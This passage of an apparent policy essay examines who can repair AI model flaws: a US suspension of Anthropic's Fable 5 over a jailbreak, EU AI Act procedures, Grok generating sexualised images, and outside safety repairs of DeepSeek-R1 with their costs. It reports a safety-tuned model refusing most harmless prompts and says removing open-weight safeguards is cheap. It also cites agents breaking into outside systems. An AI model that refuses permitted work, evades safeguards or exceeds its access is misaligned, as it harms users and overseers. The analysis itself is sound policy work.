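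When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could do the same work. If Anthropic was right that the work was routine, this makes sense, but the repair did little for security. If the work was dangerous, as the government believed, passing it to Opus 4.8 is a strange remedy. The repair still satisfied the people who had the power to end the suspension.

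In this case, someone other than the owner checked the repair, which doesn't happen with most safety fixes. CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, even though weakness in the old ones had prompted the order. When Lutnick announced the end of the controls, he referred to his department's evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands but gave no test results, so customers have to rely on Anthropic's summary.

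Anthropic also made promises that go well beyond fixing the flaw. It will give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, assign staff and computing power to joint research, and report significant jailbreaks quickly. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and could hardly accept a continuing risk that the government might switch off its models.

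### Customers during the suspension

If the clinic had built its assistant on Fable 5, it would have lost the model without warning on a Friday night. During the 18-day suspension, the assistant would normally have handled about 24,000 conversations and given unsafe dosage advice in 120 of them. The suspension would have prevented those 120 bad answers by accident, but it would also have prevented about 23,880 good ones. Pinning a version would not have helped, because the order covered the whole model.

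Anthropic's other models kept running, so most customers could move to Opus 4.8 or to another supplier. Those who had already tested their instructions and filters on a second model could switch quickly. The law firm Steptoe advised its clients not to let anything critical depend on one model. It added that global firms might one day have to use citizenship to decide which staff may use which tools.

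Security teams were in a worse position because they had been using Mythos 5 for work that other models did less well. On 26 June Lutnick restored access for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, but the letter described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) allowed him to change the list at any time. Foreign organisations that had used the model to protect their systems still had no access. Even after 1 July, customers who bought Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait for those services to restore it.

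One customer, the US legal-technology company Legion LegalTech, asked a federal judge on 23 June to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). It dropped the case once the models were available again, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). A customer can therefore challenge a suspension, but an order that lasts less than three weeks may end before a judge rules.

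### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation requires. Kessler told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the letter because the law did not require them to.

US export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the US as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. This rule fits a model's weights fairly well, since they are the technology itself, but users of a hosted model never receive the weights.

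Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that such access counts as an export. The Commerce Department decided in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself release it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The department could reply that a foreign rival can train a copy on the model's answers. But the rule on deemed exports leaves out finished programs, the essay argues, even though engineers can, with difficulty, work backwards from one to something like its source code.

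The letter also relied on a regulation about military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, but it restricted foreign nationals from every country. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is somewhat more sympathetic to the government and considers its legal theory plausible. A model's answers might count as controlled technology if they help someone build a cyberweapon, but that would more easily justify controlling particular answers than banning all foreign use. Rozenshtein also notes that in January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which it would hardly have needed if the law already covered remote access.

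No court has ruled on the theory, so the government could still use it for the next model. When a member of Congress asked how the government could make another company come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". An executive order of 2 June 2026 created the voluntary scheme he meant, which lets developers show the government a new model up to 30 days before release.

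In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe models through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Europe comes closest to having such a process.

### The EU's procedure

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) puts the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, in charge of overseeing general-purpose AI models. Articles 89 to 93 cover the steps from a complaint to a correction.

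| Article | Who acts | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| 89 | A company that builds an AI system on the model | Complain to the AI Office, giving the facts, the rule it thinks the owner broke and its reasons |
| 90 | The scientific panel, a group of independent experts | Send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level |
| 91 | The Commission | Demand documents and information by a set date |
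| 92 | The AI Office, or experts whom the Commission appoints | Evaluate the model, with access through an API or other technical means, including source code |
| 93 | The Commission | Request compliance or mitigation, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine an owner that fails to comply with what the Act calls a "request", gives misleading information, or refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so an owner with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A 1% chance of a €600 million fine has an expected cost of €6 million, which is more than the repair would cost in the earlier example of an owner that would rather leave a flaw alone. The owner can answer the Commission's preliminary findings before it has to pay, and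 the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

A clinic in the EU that has built its own assistant could complain under Article 89. But it would have to argue that the owner broke a rule, and a wrong dose is not in itself a breach. Its best argument may come from Article 53, which requires an owner to give companies that build on its model enough information to understand the model's abilities and limits. If the owner knew about the dosage error and left it out of the documentation, the clinic would have grounds for a complaint. Even then, the owner might only have to correct the documentation, not the model.

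The Commission can request mitigation only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely. A jailbreak that unlocks expert hacking could qualify, but a model giving the wrong dose for one medicine probably would not, even though the error could kill somebody. Article 93 does not set the same condition for a withdrawal or recall, which must be "necessary and appropriate". None of these five articles sets a deadline for the AI Office to answer a complaint.

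If the Commission had received Amazon's report, it could have asked Anthropic for its own tests and then had experts try the jailbreak on Fable 5 and on weaker models. The strongest argument against the US order would have emerged before any customer lost the model. But the letters and tests would have taken several weeks, and if the jailbreak had been universal and criminals had already been using it, everyone would have been exposed during that time. The quickest route to a fix may be the talks that the Act allows the AI Office to hold with an owner before it makes a formal request. If the owner of a high-risk model offers a repair during those talks, the Commission can make the promise binding.

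There is little experience of enforcement so far. Owners' duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them began only on 2 August 2026, and models on sale before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the Act, mainly to postpone duties for high-risk AI systems, which fall under a different part of the law.

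The first serious use of the powers may concern the AI agents that broke into outside systems during tests. Euronews reported in October 2026 that the Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers think the Act does not cover this conduct because it exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. If they are right, the Commission could act against a flaw in a released model but not against how the company tested it before release.

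### Sexualised images made with Grok

From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by X's owner xAI, to undress women in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly, so anyone could see the flaw. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

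| January 2026 | What governments did | What X and xAI changed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, demanded an explanation by 9 January | |
| 8 | The European Commission ordered X to keep its documents about Grok | |
| 9 | | Limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 | Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok | |
| 12 | Ofcom opened a formal investigation | |
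| 14 | California's attorney general opened an investigation | Announced that Grok on X would stop editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes, with further blocks by location |
| 16 | California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop creating and sharing such images | |
| 26 | The Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms | |

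The first change reduced the number of people who could misuse the tool but left paying users free to do so. The second, made nine days after Ofcom's demand, dealt with the behaviour itself. It came soon after two countries had blocked access entirely, so the blocks may have had more effect than the letters. But so many governments acted in the same fortnight that nobody can separate their effects.

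Nine Reuters reporters then tested whether the change worked. They uploaded photographs of themselves and each other and asked Grok to alter them, often telling it that the person pictured had not agreed. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in mid-January, just after the announcement, and for 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. With so few prompts, the drop could be due to chance. Rival chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same or very similar requests.

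Meanwhile, Grok's public account on X was producing far fewer such pictures. Its owner had largely corrected the flaw where the public could see it, but the same model still made the images in private conversations. Regulators had told xAI what to stop but had not specified a test that the repaired system must pass. They could have chosen several hundred prompts, kept them secret, and run them on X, in Grok's own app and on its website after each change. This would take less work than checking doses, because a reviewer can judge an image in seconds.

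Governments had strong evidence in this case, and much better grounds for a quick order than the US had with Fable 5. Millions of images were already public, other companies' models showed that a fix was possible, and the people harmed had never chosen to use the product. Even so, the repair these governments got was less complete than the one the US got.

### Political use of the power

Anthropic and the Trump administration were already in conflict when the order arrived. Earlier in 2026, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled it a supply-chain risk, a designation no US company had received before, and Anthropic challenged this in court. After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that each passing day proved the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out.

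None of this proves that politics caused the order. Amazon's report was real, and officials had a reason to single out Anthropic, since one told Axios that no other company's models had reached the level of Mythos. OpenAI also had to submit a model to government reviews, which it called unsustainable. But the order contained no published standard, so outsiders cannot check whether the government would have treated a friendlier company the same way. Rozenshtein wants Congress to define when the government may switch a model off and how it must decide. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, similarly complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply to all.

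The dispute with the Pentagon also shows that a government's interests, like an owner's, can differ from the public's. One department wanted Anthropic to remove restrictions on its models, while another suspended the models because their restrictions were too weak. Within the same half-year, the government was a customer for the technology, a potential target of it and the judge of its safety. Customers can respond to a private owner's decision by going to a competitor, but a US government order can apply to every US owner, and those owners make most of the leading models.

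Fear of such an order can also change what owners do when nobody has found a flaw. A person familiar with the June order called it a "de-facto licensing regime" and predicted that companies would avoid antagonizing the White House. An owner with that fear has a reason to fix whatever worries officials before it fixes the clinic's dosage error.

### Who sees new models first

By July the US government was also deciding who could use some new models. Anthropic had itself chosen the members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, cites a CNBC report that both programmes' member lists now needed government approval. The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

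Anthropic had given officials some cause for concern. Before Fable 5 came out, the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, to receive Mythos. Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having links to China. According to a source close to Anthropic, the developer quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The firm named in press reports denied having links to China. Governments know things about foreign companies that an AI developer cannot easily find out.

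The UK's AISI is under no comparable suspicion, and it helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. Yet in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models until US authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) attributes the story to Politico, whose sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The companies released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, two days before Politico published. A senior US official explained that "they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model.

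A reasonable argument for letting one government go first is that a model that can find unknown vulnerabilities is sensitive, and each extra tester adds some risk of a leak. But the AISI is one of the few public bodies with the skill to test frontier models, and two teams working separately will find flaws that one team misses. If US testing takes up most of the time before a release, British testers get little or no time. They can still examine the public version, but by then any flaw they find has already reached users.

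## What changes when outsiders hold the weights

Even when a government or an evaluator gets the owner to fix a hosted model, the owner's engineers make the change. If the owner publishes the weights, anyone with suitable computers can change their own copy, making it safer or less safe.

### What a holder of the weights can do

If the clinic moves its assistant to an open-weight model and finds the same wrong dose there, it can train the model on corrected answers. Unlike a customer who fine-tunes on the owner's servers, it can keep the corrected model for as long as it likes. The UK's AISI describes such models as a dependable base that "providers can't change or deprecate". Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, adds that nobody can raise the price of a model that runs on your own machine.

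A holder can also inspect the model's internals without negotiating for access. AISI notes that some safety research, including work by its own Model Transparency team, requires the weights. But the weights don't include the training data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives the Chinese company DeepSeek a score of zero for disclosing how it acquired its data. A university helping the clinic could find which activations lead to the wrong dose, but could not check whether the training text contained the wrong number.

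Some outsiders use open weights to avoid safeguards that block legitimate work. In July 2026 Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, to analyse data from the attack by OpenAI's agents. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports fears that US companies' restrictions on cybersecurity work could drive customers to Chinese rivals.

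Finally, anyone who holds the weights can publish a repaired copy if the licence allows it. Moonshot attached a restrictive licence to Kimi K3, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, so the clinic should read the terms before it plans a repair.

### A repair of DeepSeek-R1, step by step

In January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers from a Cisco subsidiary and the University of Pennsylvania then tried 50 harmful prompts on the model, and all 50 worked. Several groups outside DeepSeek tried to correct this.

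*RealSafe-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest account of how this was done. The researchers worked on five smaller versions of R1, which DeepSeek had made by training other companies' open-weight models on R1's answers.

1. They collected prompts with clearly harmful aims from two existing datasets, including jailbreaks.
2. They sent the prompts to the full DeepSeek-R1 with an instruction to look for legal and ethical risks while reasoning, and to refuse outright if it found an obvious one.
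3. They discarded every answer that lacked a clear refusal. This left 10,000 examples for direct requests and 5,000 for jailbreaks.
4. They fine-tuned the five smaller models on these examples in a single pass, 128 at a time, which makes about 117 updates to the weights.
5. They ran the original and repaired models on the same tests of safety and general ability.
6. They published the repaired weights.

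The second step matters most. R1 often mentioned a risk in its reasoning and then complied anyway, so the researchers concluded that it could recognise danger but had not learned how to respond. They also wanted examples in the model's own style, because earlier work had found that training a reasoning model on short, ready-made refusals weakened its reasoning.

*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* found that directly copying R1's safe answers barely improved safety until the researchers dealt with five risky patterns in the examples. RealSafe-R1's instruction and filtering may explain why it did better.

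The clinic could adapt the method to correct the wrong dose its model gives. It would show the model the approved leaflet, ask it several thousand questions about the medicine, and have a pharmacist discard the wrong answers. It would then train the model on the remaining questions and answers, without the leaflet, so that it learned to give the right dose on its own.

### Repaired models that refuse too much

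The table shows results for two of the five models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

| Test | 7B before | 7B after | 32B before | 32B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score under one type of jailbreak (0 is best, 1 is worst) | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Harmful prompts refused outright | 35.5% | 98.0% | 26.5% | 81.0% |
| Harmless prompts refused outright | 8.4% | 88.8% | 4.8% | 18.8% |
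| Score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition | 62.2% | 59.1% | 73.6% | 70.1% |
| Average of five tests of general ability | 55.7 | 56.0 | 69.7 | 70.3 |

The repair made both models much safer and only slightly reduced their mathematical ability. The larger model solved about one fewer of the 30 problems on AIME 2024. But the smaller model refused about 222 of 250 harmless prompts after the repair, up from about 21. The researchers describe this effect across their models as a "slight increase", which is hard to reconcile with their own results. The harmless prompts in this test resemble dangerous ones, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals, but the model could still refuse a parent who asks how much paracetamol is too much for a child.

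After the repair, the 32B model still complied fully 31.8% of the time on harmful prompts that real people had sent to ChatGPT, down from 49.8%.

Researchers use the term "safety tax" for the ability a model loses through safety training. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it for reasoning as J(θ₀) − J(θ), the model's reasoning score before the repair minus its score afterwards, or zero if the score did not fall. By this definition, the 32B model's tax was 3.5 points on AIME. If J is instead the average of the five general tests, the 7B model's tax was zero because its average rose slightly, even though the repaired model refused almost nine in ten harmless prompts. A clinic choosing a repaired model should therefore look for a test of needless refusals as well as a low safety tax.

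The download page for the smaller model, *RealSafe-R1-7B*, does not mention the refusals. It describes the model as safer "while maintaining its original capabilities".

Researchers tried to reduce the tax in 2026. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) surveys several methods, including one that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training. *SAVeR²* first trains a model to consider safety in its reasoning, then selects examples of moderate difficulty, then rewards the model for answers that software can verify. The last step could suit the clinic, since software can compare a dose with an approved list.

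### Two models named DeepSeek-R1-Safe

Two other groups published repairs of the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, and both called the result DeepSeek-R1-Safe. The repairs used different data, so a customer who reads about one version should check that the version it downloads is the same one.

China Unicom, a telecommunications company, made the first of these fixes in March 2025. Its researchers, Zhang, Lei and colleagues, fine-tuned all seven R1 models on about 50,000 examples. They mixed safety examples with reasoning exercises to protect the models' other abilities, then tested the models in Chinese.

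| Average across seven models | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Risky content correctly identified | 73.6% | 84.4% |
| Risky questions refused | 60.5% | 68.9% |
| Risky questions answered responsibly | 53.0% | 67.7% |
| Harmful answers | 2.8% | 1.3% |

The researchers write that refusals rose by 18.39 percentage points, but their own figures give a rise of 8.39. Coding scores fell by 0.3% to 4.1%, and mathematics and science scores rose for some models and fell for others. The tests did not measure refusals of harmless questions, so the repair may have made these more common, as happened with RealSafe-R1.

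Zhejiang University and Huawei released the other DeepSeek-R1-Safe in September 2025. They trained it first on examples of safe reasoning in Chinese and English, then with reinforcement learning. Jackson (2025) reports in *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Content Rules* that the model blocked 14 common threats nearly 100% of the time, but jailbreaks only a little over 40% of the time.

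These projects also show that whoever repairs a model decides what counts as safe. Huawei described its version as "nearly 100 percent successful" at preventing discussion of politically sensitive topics, according to The Standard's *China's Huawei co-develops DeepSeek model, improves censoring*. China Unicom's full model improved most at recognising incitement to separatism. Users who object to these standards can choose or make another copy, whereas users of a hosted model get the standard its owner chose. DeepSeek apparently had no part in Huawei's project and did not need to approve it.

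### How far a repair spreads

When the clinic publishes a repaired copy, nobody else's assistant changes. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, describe how people fine-tune a published model, compress it, merge it with others, build it into agents and upload the result again. The developer can't update these copies and may not know they exist. To adopt the repair, a clinic that has already fine-tuned its own copy has to repeat that training on the repaired model and test it again.

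Suppose 100 clinics each run a copy that gives 200 bad answers a month, or 20,000 altogether. One clinic publishes a repair, and each month a tenth of the clinics still using the flawed model switch to the repaired one. The total number of bad answers from then on is

20,000 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 20,000 / 0.1 = 200,000

If the owner hosted the model for all 100 clinics, it would cause the same number by waiting ten months and then repairing every copy at once. In general, if a share p of the remaining clinics switches to the repaired model each month, a published repair does as much good as a hosted repair that arrives 1/p months later. That delay is four months if a quarter of the remaining clinics switch each month and two months if half do.

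Hosting is therefore better for the clinics as a group if the owner acts quickly, and open weights are better if the owner would take a year or never act. With open weights, the clinic that made the repair stops its own bad answers immediately, but in this example 28 of the 100 clinics would still be running the flawed model after a year.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can correct the dose | The owner | Each holder, in its own copy |
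| When work can start | When the owner agrees | As soon as a holder has the skills and computers |
| Who receives the repair | Every customer, at once | The holder, and anyone who installs its published copy |
| How long the clinic can keep a version | Until the owner retires it | As long as it can run it |
| Who can withdraw the model in an emergency | The owner | Nobody |

### People who do not want the repair

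A repair that teaches a model to refuse works only where someone installs it. A clinic might switch to RealSafe-R1 to protect its patients, but someone who wants instructions for a crime will use the original model. Outside repairs are therefore much more useful against wrong drug doses, which nobody wants, than against jailbreaks.

The freedom to retrain a model also lets people remove its safeguards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by that model's developer, acknowledges this. It rates the model's own safety as moderate and says a separate risk-control system raises it to a "superior standard". Anyone who downloads only the weights needs to build an equivalent system.

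Removing safeguards can be cheap. Vonk puts the cost at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, which Zhipu AI released in August 2026. Attackers may not have to spend that much. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests by Anthropic's researchers. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards.

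Anthropic sells a hosted competitor, so it benefits from this comparison. But the weakness matters because of what GLM-5.3 can do. It built a complete attack on a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release publicly, did so in 56. Fasano and colleagues accept that defenders can use these abilities too.

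Safeguards can also weaken by accident. China Unicom's researchers found that four of the six open-weight Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek retrained to reason like R1 became worse at recognising risky content. One model's score fell from 91.6% to 81.9%. A clinic that fine-tunes a model to improve its dosing advice could do similar damage without noticing, which is a good reason to repeat the safety tests after any training.

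Some strong open-weight models are less dangerous than GLM-5.3. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July, before Moonshot published its weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, K3 failed all 41 tasks that required taking control of Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the strongest comparison models completed 20 on average. But K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying.

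### Computers and skill

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 35 chips with 80 gigabytes apiece, and running the model would take more. Training a model takes several times as much memory as running it. Specialist firms can manage this. The security company Irregular tested a self-hosted copy in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. A clinic would probably have to rent the computers and hire someone to use them.

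Huawei used 1,000 of its Ascend chips to train its repaired version of the full DeepSeek-R1, according to The Standard, and Zhejiang University and Huawei's *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架* lists eight servers as the minimum for running it. Smaller models are far easier to repair. UCSC-VLAA's *STAR1-R1-Distill-7B*, a repaired 7-billion-parameter model, needed only 1,000 training examples. The clinic could afford a repair like that, but a small model may make more dosage mistakes even before it is repaired.

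The strongest open-weight models also trail the frontier, by about three months on one index in December 2026. A clinic that switches to one may replace one flaw with several. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a comparison of how leading models behave as autonomous agents, in which the open-weight models did worst. For an assistant that only answers questions, that comparison matters less than a test of the doses it gives.

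### What Moonshot left out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Publishing the weights gives outsiders control over their own copies, but the developer has already decided what the model learned. Moonshot made one such decision openly in October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training because it did not want to extend what freely available models could do.

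| Model | Share of tasks solved on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts lowered K3.1 Pro's score by 9.5 points. Without them, it would have gained 57.2 points over K3, so the cuts removed about a sixth of the increase. The released model is still more than twice as good at this work as K3. A rival model scored higher, so the cuts probably did little to limit what attackers can get. All the figures come from Moonshot.

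Moonshot could compare the two versions and choose which to release. Outsiders got the version that scored 81%. Those who think it is too capable can train their own copies to refuse hacking requests, but everyone else's copy will still score 81%.

The developer can also improve a model in ways that few outsiders could match. Moonshot AI made K3.1 Pro by giving K3 much more training, which its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* says covered hundreds of areas of use. On the company's own stress test, the share of false claims fell from 23.4% to 8.3%. An improvement of that size in medical answers would help the clinic more than correcting one dose. To benefit, the clinic would have to install the new model and check whether the wrong dose had returned.

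### Openness and concentrated power

The case for publishing weights concerns who holds power as well as who can adjust a safety fix. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, made this case in July 2023 in response to a proposal for licensing frontier models. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) distinguishes a full model from a restricted service such as ChatGPT. People with the full model can retrain it, study it and use it to build better models, while everyone else sees it through "a small window". Howard argues that if AI becomes extremely powerful, the companies that hold the weights will have an advantage over everyone else, including the governments that are supposed to regulate them.

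Howard also argues that secrecy may fail to keep dangerous people out, because weights are only numbers that a thief can copy. Ambitious people would try to steal them, bribe somebody for them or get a job that gives them access. Howard would rather have experts across society use the best models to find threats and defend against them, as happens with open-source software. Under this approach, he thinks regulation should focus on risky uses, such as medicine, rather than on model development.

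When Howard wrote this, open models were weaker than GPT-4, and nobody could download one that built working cyberattacks. Now that people can, the argument depends more on whether defenders can keep up. They must find repairs and install them on every computer, because an attacker needs only one that is unpatched. This objection doesn't apply to the clinic's wrong dose, where having more people look for mistakes only helps.

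In the 2026 essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. But Konwinski thinks the AI debate has hardly examined the assumption that centralising access makes people safer. Konwinski argues that medicine, aviation and engineering became safer because capable people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes: "Safety is error correction". On this view, fewer mistakes will be found if only a few companies let people work at the frontier.

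Konwinski's main example is Anthropic's abandoned plan to lower Claude's performance for some researchers without telling them. Konwinski objects that the company "assumed the decision was theirs to make", since good intentions don't amount to a system of government. The essay includes little discussion of whether the plan was sensible.

The comparison with aviation supports both sides of the debate over open weights. Investigators and engineers outside an aircraft maker help find dangerous faults, and a regulator can then ground every plane of that type. Open weights let outsiders look for faults in a model, but if they find a dangerous one, nobody can withdraw every copy of the model.

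Toh and Jain, of the SAFE AI Foundation, argue for restricting the most capable models for this reason. Their proposal would have regulators, not developers, sort AI systems into three tiers:

- Tier 1 covers systems for education, with limited abilities and normally open weights.
- Tier 2 covers research and business use. As the models become more capable, users have to register, prove their identity or accept monitoring, and the weights may be open or available only to approved people.
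- Tier 3 covers frontier systems. Vetted organisations get controlled access, and nobody publishes the weights.

A regulator would score each system from 1 to 3 on capability, autonomy, the consequences of its area of use, and its purpose and safety record. The highest score would decide the tier, so a model that scored 2, 3, 1 and 2 would go into Tier 3 because it can act with little supervision. This rule is cautious, and it would probably prevent the clinic from downloading any frontier model it wanted.

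The best argument for the proposal is the one Shevlane made for hosting, that nobody can recall published weights if someone later discovers a dangerous ability. Toh and Jain add that tests before release reveal little about modified copies, whose safeguards may be gone.

Putting regulators in charge answers only part of Howard's objection. Toh and Jain admit that their system would concentrate capability in fewer hands, that weights leak, and that some developers will publish anyway. A commentary in Lawfare goes further and calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". That is probably too pessimistic about the very best models, since even a few months' delay gives defenders time to patch. But one country's tiers probably would not have stopped the release of GLM-5.3.

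Which position is stronger depends on the flaw. Openness works well when the flaw affects the clinic's dose, because the person who can repair the model also wants it repaired, and a delay elsewhere harms only those who haven't installed the repair. Central control works better for a jailbreak that helps people attack strangers, provided the owner uses its power to fix the flaw. Toh and Jain's tiers preserve that power but do not require the owner to use it.

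### Arrangements between hosting and publication

Owners can let outsiders hold or test a model without giving the weights to everyone, for example by sharing them only with vetted institutions. A medicines regulator or a teaching hospital could keep a copy under strict security, find the cause of the wrong dose and train a corrected version. The owner could then test that version and use it for every customer. The institution could do everything in the RealSafe-R1 example except publish the result, but it would still need the owner's agreement to repair the hosted model.

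Each additional copy gives thieves another target. If 20 institutions each had an independent 1% chance of losing the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18% (1 − 0.99^20). That risk may be acceptable for a model whose main risk is bad medical advice, but not for one that can build cyberattacks.

Another arrangement gives vetted testers time to evaluate a model before everyone gets the weights. Zhipu AI held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety evaluation with selected security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The delay gave the company a last chance to make changes that would reach every copy of the model. But Anthropic found in tests that the released safeguards were easy to get past, so the two weeks of evaluation did not produce strong ones. The partners could find problems, but Zhipu AI decided whether to fix them before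 release.

A publicly funded model would change the owner's incentives. Konwinski proposes a research commons in which universities, companies and public bodies would share frontier-scale computing, leading models and skilled staff. Governments and philanthropists would pay for it. Training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, and Konwinski concedes that the commons could not match the largest companies' budgets, but it might find methods that those companies overlook.

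A public owner could count all the harm a flaw does, not just the harm that reduces revenue, so it would have a reason to make some repairs that a company would refuse. It could also be slow, short of money or under political pressure, and a clinic using its hosted model would still have to wait for it to make the repair. If the owner also published the weights, the clinic could repair the model itself, but publishing them would carry all the risks of open release.

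Public funders could achieve something sooner by maintaining existing open-weight models. A health service could pay a team to correct dosage errors in the models its hospitals use, test each repair for lost abilities and needless refusals, and tell every hospital when to update. This would raise the share of hospitals that switch to the repaired model each month, which largely determines how much good a published repair does. The team would also be responsible for catching a repaired model that refuses 222 of 250 harmless questions before a hospital installs it.

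## Terms that would oblige a company to repair a flaw

A health service can repair its own copy of an open-weight model, but only the owner can change the clinic's hosted model. A contract or a law could oblige the owner to repair flaws. It would have to specify who may report a flaw, who grades its severity, how long the owner has to repair it, how to tell whether the repair worked, and what happens if the owner refuses.

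*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the power to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, stop the system and reverse it. The clinic can detect the wrong dose and complain about it, but cannot stop the shared model or reverse a change to it. The paper proposes building control in stages. A company first publishes who can stop its systems, then signs a contract that gives an outsider that power. Finally, a law makes the arrangement last.

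They support this mostly with historical examples. They list fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to vehicle recalls, as illustrations rather than evidence that the same rules would work for AI. Three of the four authors also work on tools for the kind of review they recommend. Their proposals are therefore worth testing against fields where companies already have a duty to correct faults.

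### Define a flaw, with public input

An owner will not repair behaviour that it considers correct, so the first clause has to define what counts as a flaw. An approved leaflet gives the right dose of paracetamol for a child, but there is no equivalent standard for whether a model should answer a parent who asks how much is too much. Customers may disagree about whether answering or refusing is the flaw.

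The owner can define a flaw alone, which is quick but lets it leave out whatever is expensive to fix. Experts know more about doses than about how much caution the public wants, which public consultation can help establish. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Microsoft AI opened a draft code of conduct for its models to six weeks of comment on 14 September 2026. Under the draft, a model must never hide its reasoning from human auditors, so hidden reasoning would count as a flaw even if it had harmed nobody. Rosenbacke and colleagues report no changes resulting from the comments.

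An older exercise did change a model's rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained one small model on the public's principles and another on its own. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias and did about as well in language and mathematics. Anthropic later added a principle from this work, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for Claude 3. The effect was small, and the company chose which principle to adopt. A stronger clause would make the owner publish its reason for rejecting each popular proposal.

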